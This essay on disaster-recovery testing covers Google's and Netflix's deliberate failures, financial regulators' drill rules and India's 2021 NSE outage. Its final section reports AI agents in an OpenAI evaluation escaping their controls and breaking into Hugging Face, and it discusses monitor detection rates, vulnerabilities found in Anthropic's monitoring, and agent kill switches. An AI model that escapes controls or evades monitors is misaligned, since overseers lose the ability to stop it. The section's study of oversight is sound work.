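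Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of a disaster and a 50% chance that its recovery plan is broken. A disaster would cost $20 million more with a broken plan than with a working one. If a full test always finds the fault and the company then repairs it, the test is worth:

5% × 50% × $20 million = $0.5 million a year

A test that costs $0.4 million is worth running, provided that figure includes the risk of the test causing an outage. For example, staff and equipment might cost $0.3 million, and a 2% chance of a $5 million outage would add $0.1 million.

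But suppose customers bear three quarters of the loss from a disaster. The test is still worth $0.5 million in total, but only $0.125 million to the company. Customers would also bear part of the loss from any outage the test caused, but this only reduces the company's cost of testing to $0.325 million. A company that considers only its own money this year will therefore rationally skip the test. With these figures, the test would pay for itself within a year only if the company bore more than three quarters of all losses.

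Losses spread beyond the company that fails. University of Georgia's *Your plan for the next system outage* reports that an AWS outage in October 2025 took roughly 2,000 organisations offline for nearly 15 hours. AWS presumably paid for only a small part of their losses, and they had little control over how it tested its recovery.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss, and a $20 million loss would be unusually large. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey in which 57% of data-centre operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. If a broken plan added only $1 million to the cost of a disaster, the test would be worth $25,000 a year. Most small companies therefore have a good reason to skip a $400,000 test, but not to skip cheaper ones.

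The calculation also counts only one year's benefit. If recovery breaks silently at a rate of 10% a year, as in Larkfield's case, a repair will probably last for several years. The company's own savings would then exceed $0.4 million in the fourth year, so the test would pay for itself if the company was willing to wait.

However, this doesn't justify a full test every year. A year after the repair, the chance that recovery is broken is only about 10%, so another test would save only about $0.1 million over the following year. The combined cost of tests and failed recoveries is lowest with a full test about every three years, so it is sensible to skip the test in the years between.

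A partial drill can also be better value than a full test. One that costs $0.1 million and finds 60% of the faults is worth $0.3 million in its first year. Its net gain is $0.2 million, compared with $0.1 million for the full test. That advantage shrinks if the company repeats the partial drill and never tests what it leaves out.

### Blame and credit

A full-scale test is also a personal risk for the manager who orders it. If it causes an outage, everybody will know who was responsible, but nobody will notice if it leads to a repair that prevents a disaster three years later.

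In the example, the test has a 2% chance of causing an outage. Skipping it leaves a 2.5% chance that year of a failed recovery, which would cost four times as much as the outage. The manager still has a reason to skip the test, because they can blame a failed recovery on the fire that preceded it but have no such excuse for an outage caused by the test.

Even a test that goes smoothly has a 50% chance of showing that the manager's own recovery plan is broken. Finding a fault could earn some credit. GitHub, for example, said that its test helped expose the bad settings, but it said this while explaining an outage that the test caused. A manager whose superiors punish outages and give no credit for finding faults will reasonably prefer a scripted drill or no drill at all.

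This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly engineers' remarks about their colleagues. Alexander (2026), in *Three Lies We Tell Ourselves about Disaster Recovery*, offers a more innocent one. Few people who take part in recovery exercises ever have to confront whether recovery would really work, because their everyday systems are so robust and perhaps because they have been lucky. They may never have weighed the risks of a realistic test.

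### Google's disaster tests

Google's engineers have deliberately broken live systems since 2006, when they founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT), according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's own account, describes an annual event that occupies hundreds of staff for several days. The organisers keep some experts and leaders from helping, so that teams can't depend on them.

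At first, the programme's teams tested only their own services. The tests had to be safe and cause no disruption, and some weren't very useful. Later the organisers took down the servers that manage Google's source code and found several critical functions that depended on them and had no copy elsewhere. After engineers fixed these, the organisers simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for which they actually took down a data centre and disconnected the campus.

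Some teams tried to move their services from the data centre to their own desktop computers, which were on the disconnected campus. The data centre's failure also broke the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of those computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent work, but the outage had affected a system needed to redirect the alerts to them. The system for approving business decisions failed over successfully, but all the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers.

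Google also tested its plan for emergency communications. In the first event, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. In a different test, a data centre running on generators needed a lot of diesel. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

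A good tabletop could have revealed that all the approvers worked in one place, but probably not the limit on callers.

Google limits the damage in several ways:

- Technical staff from different departments review every test, which must come with a plan for undoing it.
- Engineers can try a new test in an isolated copy of the system first, though the copy may have different settings from the real one.
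- A service that would certainly fail can stay out of the test, but Google counts it as having failed.
- Experts in a command centre watch all the tests and step in when something unexpected happens.

Larkfield could easily adopt the rule about services that would certainly fail, by leaving the login server running and recording that login failed.

These precautions don't remove all the risk. *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that the tests have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue, but it gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether the tests paid for themselves. It also reports that in a more recent event the organisers took down several groups of machines and offices without notice, and staff resolved most of the problems "painlessly". Still, Kripa Krishnan, who led the tests, told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

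The tests were practical partly because Google prepared for them all year. Teams continually tested smaller failures, which left the annual event free for problems involving several teams, and everyone needed to fix an accident was already on hand. Senior support also reduced the risk to managers. Ben Treynor, the vice president of operations, championed the programme, and according to the account, staff must fix errors without reprimanding the people involved.

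### Netflix's deliberate failures

Netflix runs its service on rented machines in Amazon's cloud. Amazon groups its data centres into zones and its zones into regions. Evans's talk *Embracing Failure*, given when Netflix had 48 million members, describes four programs that deliberately cause problems.

| Program | What it does | What Netflix learned |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos Monkey | Shuts down single virtual machines during business hours | Automatic replacement worked, but machines that held data caused problems. |
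| Chaos Gorilla | Simulates the loss of one of three zones | Some programs could not use another zone, and some backup measures prevented failover. |
| Chaos Kong | Simulates the loss of a region | Failover worked, but staff had to turn off the automatic forecasting of how many machines to run. |
| Latency Monkey | Makes services reply slowly or return errors | Teams did not know all their dependencies, and some opted out of the tests. |

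The zone tests caused so much trouble that Netflix engineers began moving traffic out of a zone in stages and carefully removing its machines instead, though they planned to resume realistic outages soon. They also moved traffic out of regions in stages, which Evans describes as "not a true regional outage simulation". These tests were partly scripted, because a staged move is easier to handle than a sudden loss, and Netflix acknowledged this.

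The engineers would also move traffic in stages if a region were failing gradually. TechRepublic's *AWS outage* reports that Netflix quickly redirected its traffic when one of Amazon's regions had a real outage, and credits the failures Netflix had deliberately caused. Those probably helped, but so did having working machines elsewhere, as it did during Cloudflare's second power cut.

In an article republished by InApps, a former Netflix engineer says the company tested region failover about once a quarter in 2013 and later about every two weeks. Testing more often caught problems earlier, and customers didn't notice the tests.

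Netflix could do this because its service was easy to divide and move. Its other regions could carry the traffic from the one under test, and it could rent extra machines. Losing one virtual machine was an everyday event that the service had to survive anyway. Engineers could also simulate a fault for a single customer account or device before trying it on everyone. If the damage is proportional to the number of users, limiting a test to 1% of them cuts the cost of a possible outage from $5 million to $50,000.

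### Systems that can't fail gradually

Organisations may avoid a full-scale test because they can't limit its effects or reverse them quickly. A test that cuts off a reactor's cooling can't be restricted to 1% of customers, and Larkfield has only one login server, so switching it off affects everyone. GitHub's failed test was tolerable because engineers could reverse it within minutes. ING couldn't reverse the damage to its hard drives, and the staff at Chernobyl had only seconds to respond.

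Google's reviews and its rule about services that would certainly fail also work for these systems, because neither depends on breaking anything gradually. Netflix's method of starting with a few users doesn't work here, but an organisation can reduce the danger in other ways. It can wait for a planned shutdown, use a copy of the system, or test new equipment before anyone depends on it, as the Chernobyl plant should have done.

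Full restoration is particularly well suited to testing on a copy. Larkfield can keep its shop open while the engineer rebuilds all four programs on rented machines, as long as those machines can't reach the back room. The test would reveal both the missing login server and the lost password without the company losing any orders, so the danger of an outage is a poor reason for a company like Larkfield to skip it. The engineer would still have to stop the restored shop from emailing real customers or charging their cards, and the company would have to pay for the rental and the staff's time.

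A government with hundreds of connected systems would find it much harder to build a copy, and the copy might miss links that exist only in the original. The government could instead rebuild its most important services first and then test how they work together. This would leave some faults undiscovered, but it would at least know which services it had never rebuilt.

Netflix's region tests are also no substitute for testing a restoration, because failover can't bring back data that a faulty command has deleted in every region. Evans lists bad code and configuration mistakes among the problems that deliberate failures don't adequately cover.

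Making tests safer and cheaper doesn't give a company more reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. In the example, even if rehearsing on a copy removed all risk of an outage, the test would still cost $0.3 million in staff and equipment, and the company would gain only $0.125 million in the first year. A company that looked no further than a year ahead would run it only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator insisted.

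## What financial regulators require and what their tests have found

When a bank or stock exchange goes down, other people can't pay their bills or sell their shares, so several governments legally require financial firms to test their recovery. The rules differ mainly in how realistic the tests have to be. The table shows whether a firm could comply with each of four sets of rules by holding an easy exercise. In the table, a "staged switchover" means that the firm announces a date well ahead and moves to its backup site for about an hour.

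| Rules | Would a tabletop be enough? | Would a short staged switchover be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: Digital Operational Resilience Act | No, except perhaps at very small firms | Probably |
| United Kingdom: impact tolerances | For some services | For most services |
| United States: Regulation SCI | No | Yes |
| India: rules for exchanges and clearing houses | No | No |

These verdicts are based on the wording of the rules, and a supervisor can demand more from a particular firm. When the rules specify a recovery test, it is usually a failover rather than a full restoration.

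### Paper tests and switchovers

Britain gives firms the most freedom. Each bank or insurer must list its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest a disruption could last before causing serious harm. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show they could stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" disruptions. *Operational resilience* (2021), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, lists testing options that include "paper-based assessments, simulations, or live-systems testing". Firms should choose among them in proportion to the harm a disruption could cause. A bank could therefore just talk through the loss of a minor service, but a supervisor would probably object if it did only that for payments.

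The PRA adds that testing "should not pose a material risk of creating a disruption". That is sensible, but a cautious manager could cite it to justify running only paper exercises.

The British guidance is stricter about what firms should look for. It says they should test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their limits, and record the ones they could not handle. A bank that follows this advice can't report that it passed every test. Restoring a service with unreliable data also counts as a failure. However, the PRA accepts that some firms could not keep operating without power, transport or telecommunications.

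The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, goes further in prescribing how firms test. Financial firms must test their recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantial change to the systems behind their critical services. All but the smallest must include cyberattacks and switchovers to backup equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which fills in the technical detail, requires the test to verify whether critical services can run on the backup "for a sufficient period of time" and whether the firm can return to normal working. A discussion can't verify either of these. Cloudflare's reluctance to switch sites in 2020 showed why the return matters too.

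The Commission doesn't say how long a sufficient period is, and it doesn't require tests to be unannounced. A bank could probably comply by announcing a Sunday switchover months ahead and running its payments from the second site until the evening. A supervisor could object by citing the standards' requirement that tests "challenge the assumptions" behind the recovery plan. The plans must also cover widespread power cuts and the absence of key staff, so the European list of disasters is harsher than the British one.

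In the United States, Regulation SCI covers stock exchanges, clearing houses (which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee trades) and some other parts of the securities market. According to the eCFR, the official online code, their recovery plans must be "reasonably designed" to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and resume trading by the next business day. Each exchange must also require selected members, such as large brokers, to take part in a test of its plan at least every 12 months, and coordinate the test with other exchanges. FindLaw's *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements* describes this as "scheduled functional and performance testing".

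That wording rules out a tabletop exercise, but it also makes advance notice part of the law. The exchange chooses the manner of the test, so a short session on a quiet Saturday would comply. The test has to be scheduled because dozens of firms can't all connect to their backup sites at once without agreeing on a date. A coordinated test can also find broken links between institutions that a bank testing alone would miss. The organisers could keep some of the surprise by announcing the date but not which systems will fail.

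### Restorations and simulated attacks

Since a switchover can't bring back deleted data, DORA also requires firms to test restoration from backups. When they restore data on their own systems, they must use machines physically and logically separate from the originals, which stops them from relying on the system they are supposed to have lost.

But firms only have to run these restoration tests "periodically", and DORA sets no minimum size for them. A bank that restored one database every few years could argue that it had complied. Larkfield's quarterly failovers would meet much of the yearly requirement. The British, American and Indian continuity rules don't set an interval for a full restoration either, which is odd because they cover switchovers at length.

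DORA's most realistic test is the threat-led penetration test, in which specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into live systems. Regulators pick out the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and these firms must undergo the test at least every three years. Regulators must approve the list of systems the test will cover, so a firm can't quietly leave out the hardest one. The largest banks must hire outside testers, and other firms may use their own staff for no more than two tests in a row. This test would be much harder to game than the drills at Y-12, where guards sometimes knew which building the mock attackers would target.

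After the test, the regulator issues an attestation, which confirms only that the firm ran the test according to the rules. A bank could receive one even if the attackers got into every system, and a director might easily mistake it for a pass. If the test stops when the attackers reach the payments database, nobody learns how long it would take to rebuild that database.

### The National Stock Exchange outage

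India had a demanding written rule two years before its longest trading outage. In March 2019 its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued *Guidelines for Business Continuity Plan (BCP) and Disaster Recovery (DR)* (2019) to exchanges, clearing houses and depositories. According to a copy from Tax Management India, the guidelines required them to run real trading from their recovery sites for two days without announcing it, to check things that "may not get tested in a planned exercise". The guidelines allowed up to four hours to recover from a real failure. An Indian trading day lasts a little over six hours, so even an exchange that met this limit could lose most of a day.

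The National Stock Exchange (NSE) in Mumbai handles more futures and options contracts than any other exchange. On 24 February 2021, less than an hour into trading, dealers noticed that its index had stopped updating. The exchange had halted all trading by 11:40, according to Bloomberg's *Two Telecom Lines Fail to Save World's Top Derivative Bourse*, and the halt lasted nearly four hours.

DCD's *NSE blames vendor logic and configuration issues for February stock exchange outage* gives the exchange's explanation. NSE had a main data centre in Mumbai, a second one nearby that received copies of its data, and a recovery site in Chennai. Digging between the two Mumbai sites made both telecom links unstable. NSE had designed the main site to carry on alone, and it had done so in earlier link failures. This time the main storage system shut out the servers that depended on it. The supplier had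 built in failover logic without documenting it or telling NSE. The clearing house lost its risk management system, which checks that traders can cover their losses, and the exchange could not safely trade without it.

The logic in the storage system was a hidden dependency that would have been hard to find in a drill. Several real link failures had caused no problems, so unplugging a cable in a test might well have caused none either.

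The drills should have prepared NSE for the next step, moving to Chennai. The exchange said that it ran recovery drills every quarter and live trading from the recovery site twice a year, as SEBI required. NSE Clearing, its clearing house, had also sent members a notice about unannounced operations from the site in June 2020. Yet trading didn't move. *Sebi asks NSE to fix individual responsibilities for trading glitch* (Modak, 2021) reported that SEBI gave the exchange three weeks to find out why and to decide who was responsible. In a bulletin that Moneylife quotes, India's central bank called the inability to switch "another important failure". The bank also blamed the breakdown of a second safeguard. India had linked its clearing houses so that one could stand in for another, but the arrangement did not work once NSE Clearing was down.

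A live session from Chennai shows that the recovery site can run the market once it has started. It gives much less evidence of whether managers will abandon the main site on a busy morning while engineers are telling them it may be back in ten minutes. If the earlier sessions all began at the opening bell, they did not test that decision and were partial drills, even though the trading was real.

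NSE and NSE Clearing later paid 726 million rupees, roughly $9 million, to settle the case with SEBI, according to Outlook Business' *NSE, Arm NCL Settle 2021's Trading Glitch Case With Sebi*.

### Live trading from the recovery site

A month after the outage SEBI tightened the rules. SEBI (2021) announced live sessions from the recovery site at four hours' notice from April and at only 45 minutes' notice from July. The requirements now stand in SEBI's *Trading Software and Technology*:

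- At least one day in every six months, the exchange must trade from its recovery site at 45 minutes' notice.
- It must also trade from there on at least two consecutive days in every six months, and these must be normal working days.
- Every quarter it must run a drill that lasts at least one full trading day. Staff from the main site may not help in any way.
- Mock sessions must include a change of site in the middle of the day.
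- After each quarterly drill, the board must see the results, and SEBI must receive them within a month.

In a real failure, an exchange has 30 minutes to declare a disaster and another 45 to get its critical systems running at the recovery site. The declaration deadline is probably the most useful change, because it stops managers from waiting all morning for a repair.

Several of these rules each guard against a particular kind of scripting. The short notice leaves little time to prepare equipment, the ban on main-site staff stops an exchange from picking its best people, and running for a full working day makes it hard to hide a system that copes for only an hour. A staged weekend switchover would not meet any of the requirements for live trading.

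The sessions in early 2024 were much less demanding. NSE told its members in late December that it would hold one on Saturday 20 January. DSIJ's *Special live trading session on Saturday, March 2nd, 2024* (2024) explains that NSE postponed the session to 2 March because the opening of a temple in Ayodhya turned 20 January into a full trading day. By March, brokers had known about the exercise for nine weeks.

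The Week's *NSE to hold special trading session on March 2 (Saturday)* (2024) reports that trading would run from the main site for 45 minutes, stop for an hour and a half, and then run from the recovery site for an hour. The main site would have a "graceful shutdown", and the exchange would cancel all outstanding orders before reopening. Prices could move by no more than 5%, according to Upstox's *NSE, BSE special LIVE trading sessions on 2nd March* (2024).

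The stated purpose was to assess whether exchanges could restore trading within the required time. But the break lasted 90 minutes, and the rules allow only 75 from a real failure to recovery, including the time for declaring a disaster. Unless the exchange finished the move early and recorded how long it took, reopening on schedule didn't show that it could meet the 45-minute recovery limit.

The session was partial as well as scripted, because it relied on computers in NSE's main data centre. Some trading firms keep their own computers there to save time, and their orders would travel from there to the recovery site. A fire in the main building would have cut those firms off.

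Later that month NSE held a harder test. It scheduled three consecutive days of ordinary trading from the recovery site, from 26 to 28 March, after a mock session on the 23rd (NSE, 2024). Running a whole market for three days is strong evidence that the site has enough capacity and that its staff know their jobs. The test meets the rule about two consecutive working days, but not the one about 45 minutes' notice, which would need a separate session.

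One of the two March exercises included a change of site in the middle of a session, and the other included real pressure, but neither included both. An exchange could pass both exercises and still fail if it had to change sites during an ordinary trading session.

Even a perfect surprise session would not reveal a software bug shared by both sites. SEBI requires the hardware and software at the two sites to match, which makes moving easier but means that both would have the same bug. The industry noticed this. NSDL's *Shifting of operations from primary site with Intra day switch over* (2024), a notice for another Saturday session on 18 May, describes a way to run NSE Clearing's business on a separate system if its own risk management software fails. The clearing houses and exchanges had rehearsed this in mock sessions for about a year.

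### The European Central Bank's 109 banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2024 it ran a stress test that assumed a cyberattack had succeeded and examined how each bank would respond and recover. According to the ECB (2024), all 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery of their computer systems and "provide evidence that it had been successful", and supervisors visited them.

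So about a quarter of the banks had to recover something, and the other 81 had to describe how they would. Questionnaires can establish that a bank has a plan, and the ECB's main published conclusion is also about having plans. Its supervisor Anneli Tuominen wrote that banks "do have high-level response and recovery frameworks in place" but still had room for improvement. Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024) lists some of the areas the ECB told them to work on, such as keeping the business going after an attack, backups and outside suppliers.

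The ECB did not release the most interesting result, which would be how many of the 28 banks recovered and how long they took. teiss' *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* reports that the ECB gave very few details of the weaknesses so as not to help hackers. That is a fair reason not to name a bank or describe a hole in its defences, but a poor reason to withhold a pass rate, since an attacker gains little from learning that, say, 19 of 28 unnamed banks met their targets.

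Even if all 28 banks succeeded, some doubt would remain about the other 81. If nine of the 109 banks could not have recovered, a random sample of 28 would miss all nine about 6% of the time.

A bank that must send in evidence of success also has good reason to pick a system it knows it can recover and to practise beforehand. The site visits would have limited this, as would the fact that the results did not affect capital requirements (the cushion of its own money that each bank has to hold). If failing had meant holding hundreds of millions of euros in extra capital, a bank would have had a much stronger motive to stage a pass. The ECB instead used the results in its yearly review of each bank. Some banks had already fixed the faults that the exercise found.

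### What British firms told their boards

In March 2026, a year after the British deadline, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published what it had learned from firms' self-assessments. The FCA looks after consumers and markets, and applies rules much like the PRA's. Each firm must write a self-assessment every year and have its board approve it.

The most striking finding concerns firms that claimed there was no scenario from which they could not recover, with no evidence that they had tested this enough. The FCA questioned whether their boards had the assurance they needed to sign such a statement, according to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), a law firm's summary. This is about as close as a regulator comes to describing false assurance. It is also an odd thing for a firm to write, because the PRA's guidance asks firms to look for scenarios that would defeat them.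 (Taken literally, the claim may even be true. A bank that needs six months to recover has still recovered.)

Some other firms reported few or no vulnerabilities and gave too little information to show whether they had looked properly. Some had not tested their plans for communicating with customers. Others had listed the technology behind their services but were vaguer about people, buildings and outside suppliers.

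The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) is more positive overall. It reports that preparing for the rules "compelled many firms to rethink their own resilience and risks". Firms had bought standby data centres and backups that nobody can alter, and had begun testing more rigorously with their suppliers, sometimes jointly, so the rules produced more than documents. However, the FCA was judging the success of its own rules, mainly from firms' written accounts of themselves, and it didn't say how many firms fell into each group.

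It also conceded that many firms would find it hard to stay within their limits after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier, the disasters people worry about most. Firms that admit this difficulty are probably better prepared than firms that can't identify any disruption they would fail to survive.

### Cost and the danger to markets

Firms have two serious objections to realistic tests, and the first is cost. SEBI's rules require an exchange to have a main site, a nearby site for copying data and a distant recovery site, preferably in a different earthquake zone and otherwise at least 500 kilometres away. The distant site needs staff as expert as those at the main one. Few businesses could afford that, and spending more doesn't always prevent outages. NSE had one after almost tripling its technology budget, to about nine billion rupees a year, over the previous three or four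 years.

Regulators answer objections to testing mostly with exemptions and proportionate requirements. DORA exempts the smallest firms from switchover tests, and the PRA lets each firm match its testing to the harm a disruption could do. The FCA also argues that investing in resilience "helps drive long-term growth", but gives no figures. A better answer is that customers bear much of the loss when a bank fails to recover.

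The other objection is that a test could cause the disaster. If a live session at the world's largest derivatives exchange went wrong on a Tuesday, it would freeze positions that banks and funds elsewhere were relying on. Here the regulators disagree with one another:

| Regulator or rules | Approach to the risk |
|---|---|
| PRA | Avoid tests that carry a material risk of disruption. |
| European Union | Attack live systems, with controls to limit any damage. |
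| SEBI | Run the real market from the recovery site on working days. |

Many banks may use the same cloud company, and an attack staged to test one of them could disrupt the others. The EU's DORA therefore lets several firms share one test of such a supplier, with one firm directing it. For ordinary work, the European Commission's standards call for strict separation of live systems from those used for development and testing. Exceptions need a good reason and approval. A cautious bank might cite this rule as a reason not to run a live recovery drill, although it is mainly about keeping unfinished software away from customers.

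SEBI's position seems the most defensible for exchanges that already have a full second site. Without a rehearsal, they would first try to run the market from that site during an emergency, with no working main site to go back to. The objection is stronger for a firm that has never tried a switchover. Such a firm should start on a Saturday, as NSE did in March 2024, and treat the result as practice.

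### Have the mandates reduced outages?

Before-and-after figures are hard to find for any of the four sets of rules, and the European ones are too recent to have any. The detailed standards for DORA's penetration tests date from February 2025, according to the Czech National Bank's *Laws and regulations*, so a bank on a three-year cycle might not finish its first test until 2028. The British deadline passed only in March 2025.

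India has the longest record, which mainly shows that a good rule can fail. In 2019 its securities regulator, SEBI, already required unannounced live trading from recovery sites. The exchange said it was complying, but it couldn't switch to its recovery site when it needed to. DBS and Citibank had also passed Singapore's required yearly tests before their 2023 outage. These cases show that compliance doesn't guarantee recovery, but not how many outages the same rules prevented.

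Counting outages would not quickly show whether stricter rules work either. Basu (2021), in *NSE outage*, called the February failure the exchange's tenth glitch in less than four years. If there were only five in the next four years, a split at least that favourable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the rules had no effect. Regulators also tend to tighten rules just after an unusually bad incident, so the following years would probably look better whatever they did.

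The number of glitches is the wrong way to judge recovery tests, which cannot prevent a cut cable but should shorten the outage that follows. There is some indirect evidence that SEBI's rule changed more than paperwork. NSE altered its trading systems to meet the new 45-minute limit and named the changes "DR 45", and its *Disaster Recovery (DR 45)* explains them to brokers. An exchange that only wanted to satisfy an auditor would be unlikely to redesign how its customers connect. The changes do not show whether NSE would meet the limit in a real outage.

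Some critics would replace this kind of supervision with penalties for downtime. Varma, in *Stock Exchange Outages*, proposes charging NSE about 2.2 billion rupees for every hour beyond the first, enough to make its shareholders "weep". For the 2021 outage, the penalty would have exceeded six billion rupees, about nine times what NSE and its clearing house paid. Shareholders would then press managers to invest, managers would write penalties into their contracts with telecom companies, and the regulator would not need to investigate causes.

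A penalty for real outages has the advantage that nobody can stage one to make it look good. A large penalty would also put more of the loss on the company that decides how much to test. But the penalty comes only after an outage, and a rare disaster may not happen during a manager's career. An hourly charge also encourages firms to reopen too soon. The PRA warns that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure that its data are correct. An exchange losing 2.2 billion rupees an hour would be tempted to resume trading before checking its data. A penalty would probably work better alongside compulsory tests than instead of them.

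Regulators could learn a lot about their own rules from records they already hold. SEBI receives the results of every quarterly drill and has investigated at least one major halt in detail, so it could compare how long exchanges take to change sites in drills and in real failures. If they take 40 minutes in drills but three hours in real failures, the drills are too easy. The rules are probably working if the times are close. SEBI could publish the comparison without naming any weaknesses.

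## What AI developers have disclosed about emergency drills

India's market regulator sees the results of every quarterly recovery drill at the stock exchanges. There is much less public evidence about AI developers' drills, and most of it comes from company policies, a survey and press reports. It also doesn't distinguish between three kinds of rehearsal that test different things.

Nearly everything that AI developers have disclosed about emergency drills concerns stopping or replacing a model. Suppose an AI agent has taken over the upkeep of Larkfield's four programs, and one night it starts deleting orders. One drill would test whether the staff can switch the agent off or go back to last month's version. Another would test whether they can restart it after a power cut. A reconstitution test would show whether they could rebuild the shop without the agent. Larkfield's staff could be very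 good at switching the agent off and still not know whether they could manage without it.

### OpenAI's yearly safety drills

OpenAI (2023) included safety drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks from its models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group would call for drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and another team would manage them. OpenAI wanted its staff to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how its response would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

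Most recovery drills don't test whether managers would decide to start a recovery. India's National Stock Exchange had a working recovery site during its 2021 outage but never moved trading there. An AI company might have to withdraw its most profitable model in an emergency because a few engineers were worried about it, and a drill could show whether its managers would agree to do so.

OpenAI's policy recommended a yearly frequency for drills but didn't require it, and the company's leadership had the final decision on drills unless the board overruled it. The policy also didn't specify what a drill had to include, so a tabletop exercise would have been enough.

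Sixteen months later, the change log of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, listed "Deprioritize safety drills" as the tenth of twelve changes. OpenAI was moving to what it considered a more durable approach, "continuously red-teaming and assessing the effectiveness of our safeguards". Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. "Deprioritize" doesn't rule out occasional drills, and the log doesn't record whether OpenAI had held any.

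There is a decent argument for the change, since a safeguard that people attack every week gets more testing than one they exercise once a year. The two methods find different faults, though. Red-teaming might show that users can get a model to help with a weapon, but it is much less likely to show whether anyone with authority would answer the phone at night or agree to withdraw the model.

Version 2 covers a little of this. OpenAI lists the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to break its rules) among the evidence it might use to judge its safeguards. That would measure a real response, though a routine one, and OpenAI's list is only illustrative.

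OpenAI's emergency procedure allows its Safety Advisory Group to fast-track a report when a severe risk develops suddenly, and the group's chair works with company leaders on an immediate response. In April 2025, OpenAI kept this procedure but stopped promising to rehearse it every year.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then overhauled its response system, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

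Like India's deadline for declaring a disaster, the 30-minute rule keeps people from putting off the decision. It also gives drills a clear pass mark, which the industry had lacked. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Three months after OpenAI had made its own drills a lower priority, they also urged developers to set escalation procedures and run regular training exercises.

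OpenAI could test the new rule by sending a convincing fake alert on a randomly chosen night and timing how long it takes every agent to stop. Axios doesn't mention such a drill. It does report OpenAI's claim that the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but a test against a known incident resembles a scripted drill because the engineers already know what the monitor has to catch.

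The claim also covers only the alert. Someone would still have had to pause the agents, and the pause would have had to reach all of them. Axios points out that there is no single plug to pull, since powerful AI systems run across many computers.

The missing drills may not be to blame for the break-in, because a yearly drill might have rehearsed a different emergency, such as a user trying to make a biological weapon.

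In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that its automated monitoring caught half of the malicious behaviour in a test. According to Axios, however, Anthropic put 40 simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials, and the monitor caught only eight of them every time and never caught 20. The other 12 must have been caught in some trials and missed in others, so the average detection rate in a single trial was between 23% and 47%. The single-trial rate matters because a real attacker might need to get past the monitor only once.

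METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which were still unfixed when Axios reported them. Results like these give little false assurance, because they show that the monitor misses a lot. But they are about detection and don't show how quickly Anthropic's staff could stop an agent after an alert.

Other companies now sell ways to stop agents. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt anything from a single request to a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials the agents need. MuleSoft says this works even if an agent tries to evade it. A customer could check that claim on a test account, and should also find out what else stops working. If Larkfield's backup program used the agent's credentials, the kill switch would stop the backups too.

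### Anthropic's promise to run exercises

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has revised many times. The wording on emergencies was at its most specific in version 2.2, from May 2025. In it, Anthropic promised to develop procedures for several kinds of incident, including:

- pausing training because a model has reached a dangerous level of capability
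- responding to a security incident involving a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model
- responding to severe jailbreaks or other vulnerabilities, if necessary by restricting access to the model

It then added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

| Version | In force from | Commitment on emergencies |
|---|---|---|
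| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Develop procedures for incidents, and probably run exercises |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Develop procedures for incidents and run exercises |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No readiness item in the list of governance commitments |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No commitment to incident procedures or exercises |

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, probably already contained the sentence about exercises. Its summary mentions the procedures, and Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 as a minor revision that amended a footnote about insiders.

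Even in the strongest version of its promise, Anthropic didn't say how often it would run exercises, what kind they would be or whether anyone outside the company would learn the results. It planned to have an outside party check about once a year that it was following the policy's main procedures. But that review was to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could have confirmed that an exercise took place even if it had gone badly.

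The three scenarios were also about stopping or containing something. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was to delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not secure the model any other way. Recovering the model after deleting every copy would require training it again, which none of the three scenarios covered.

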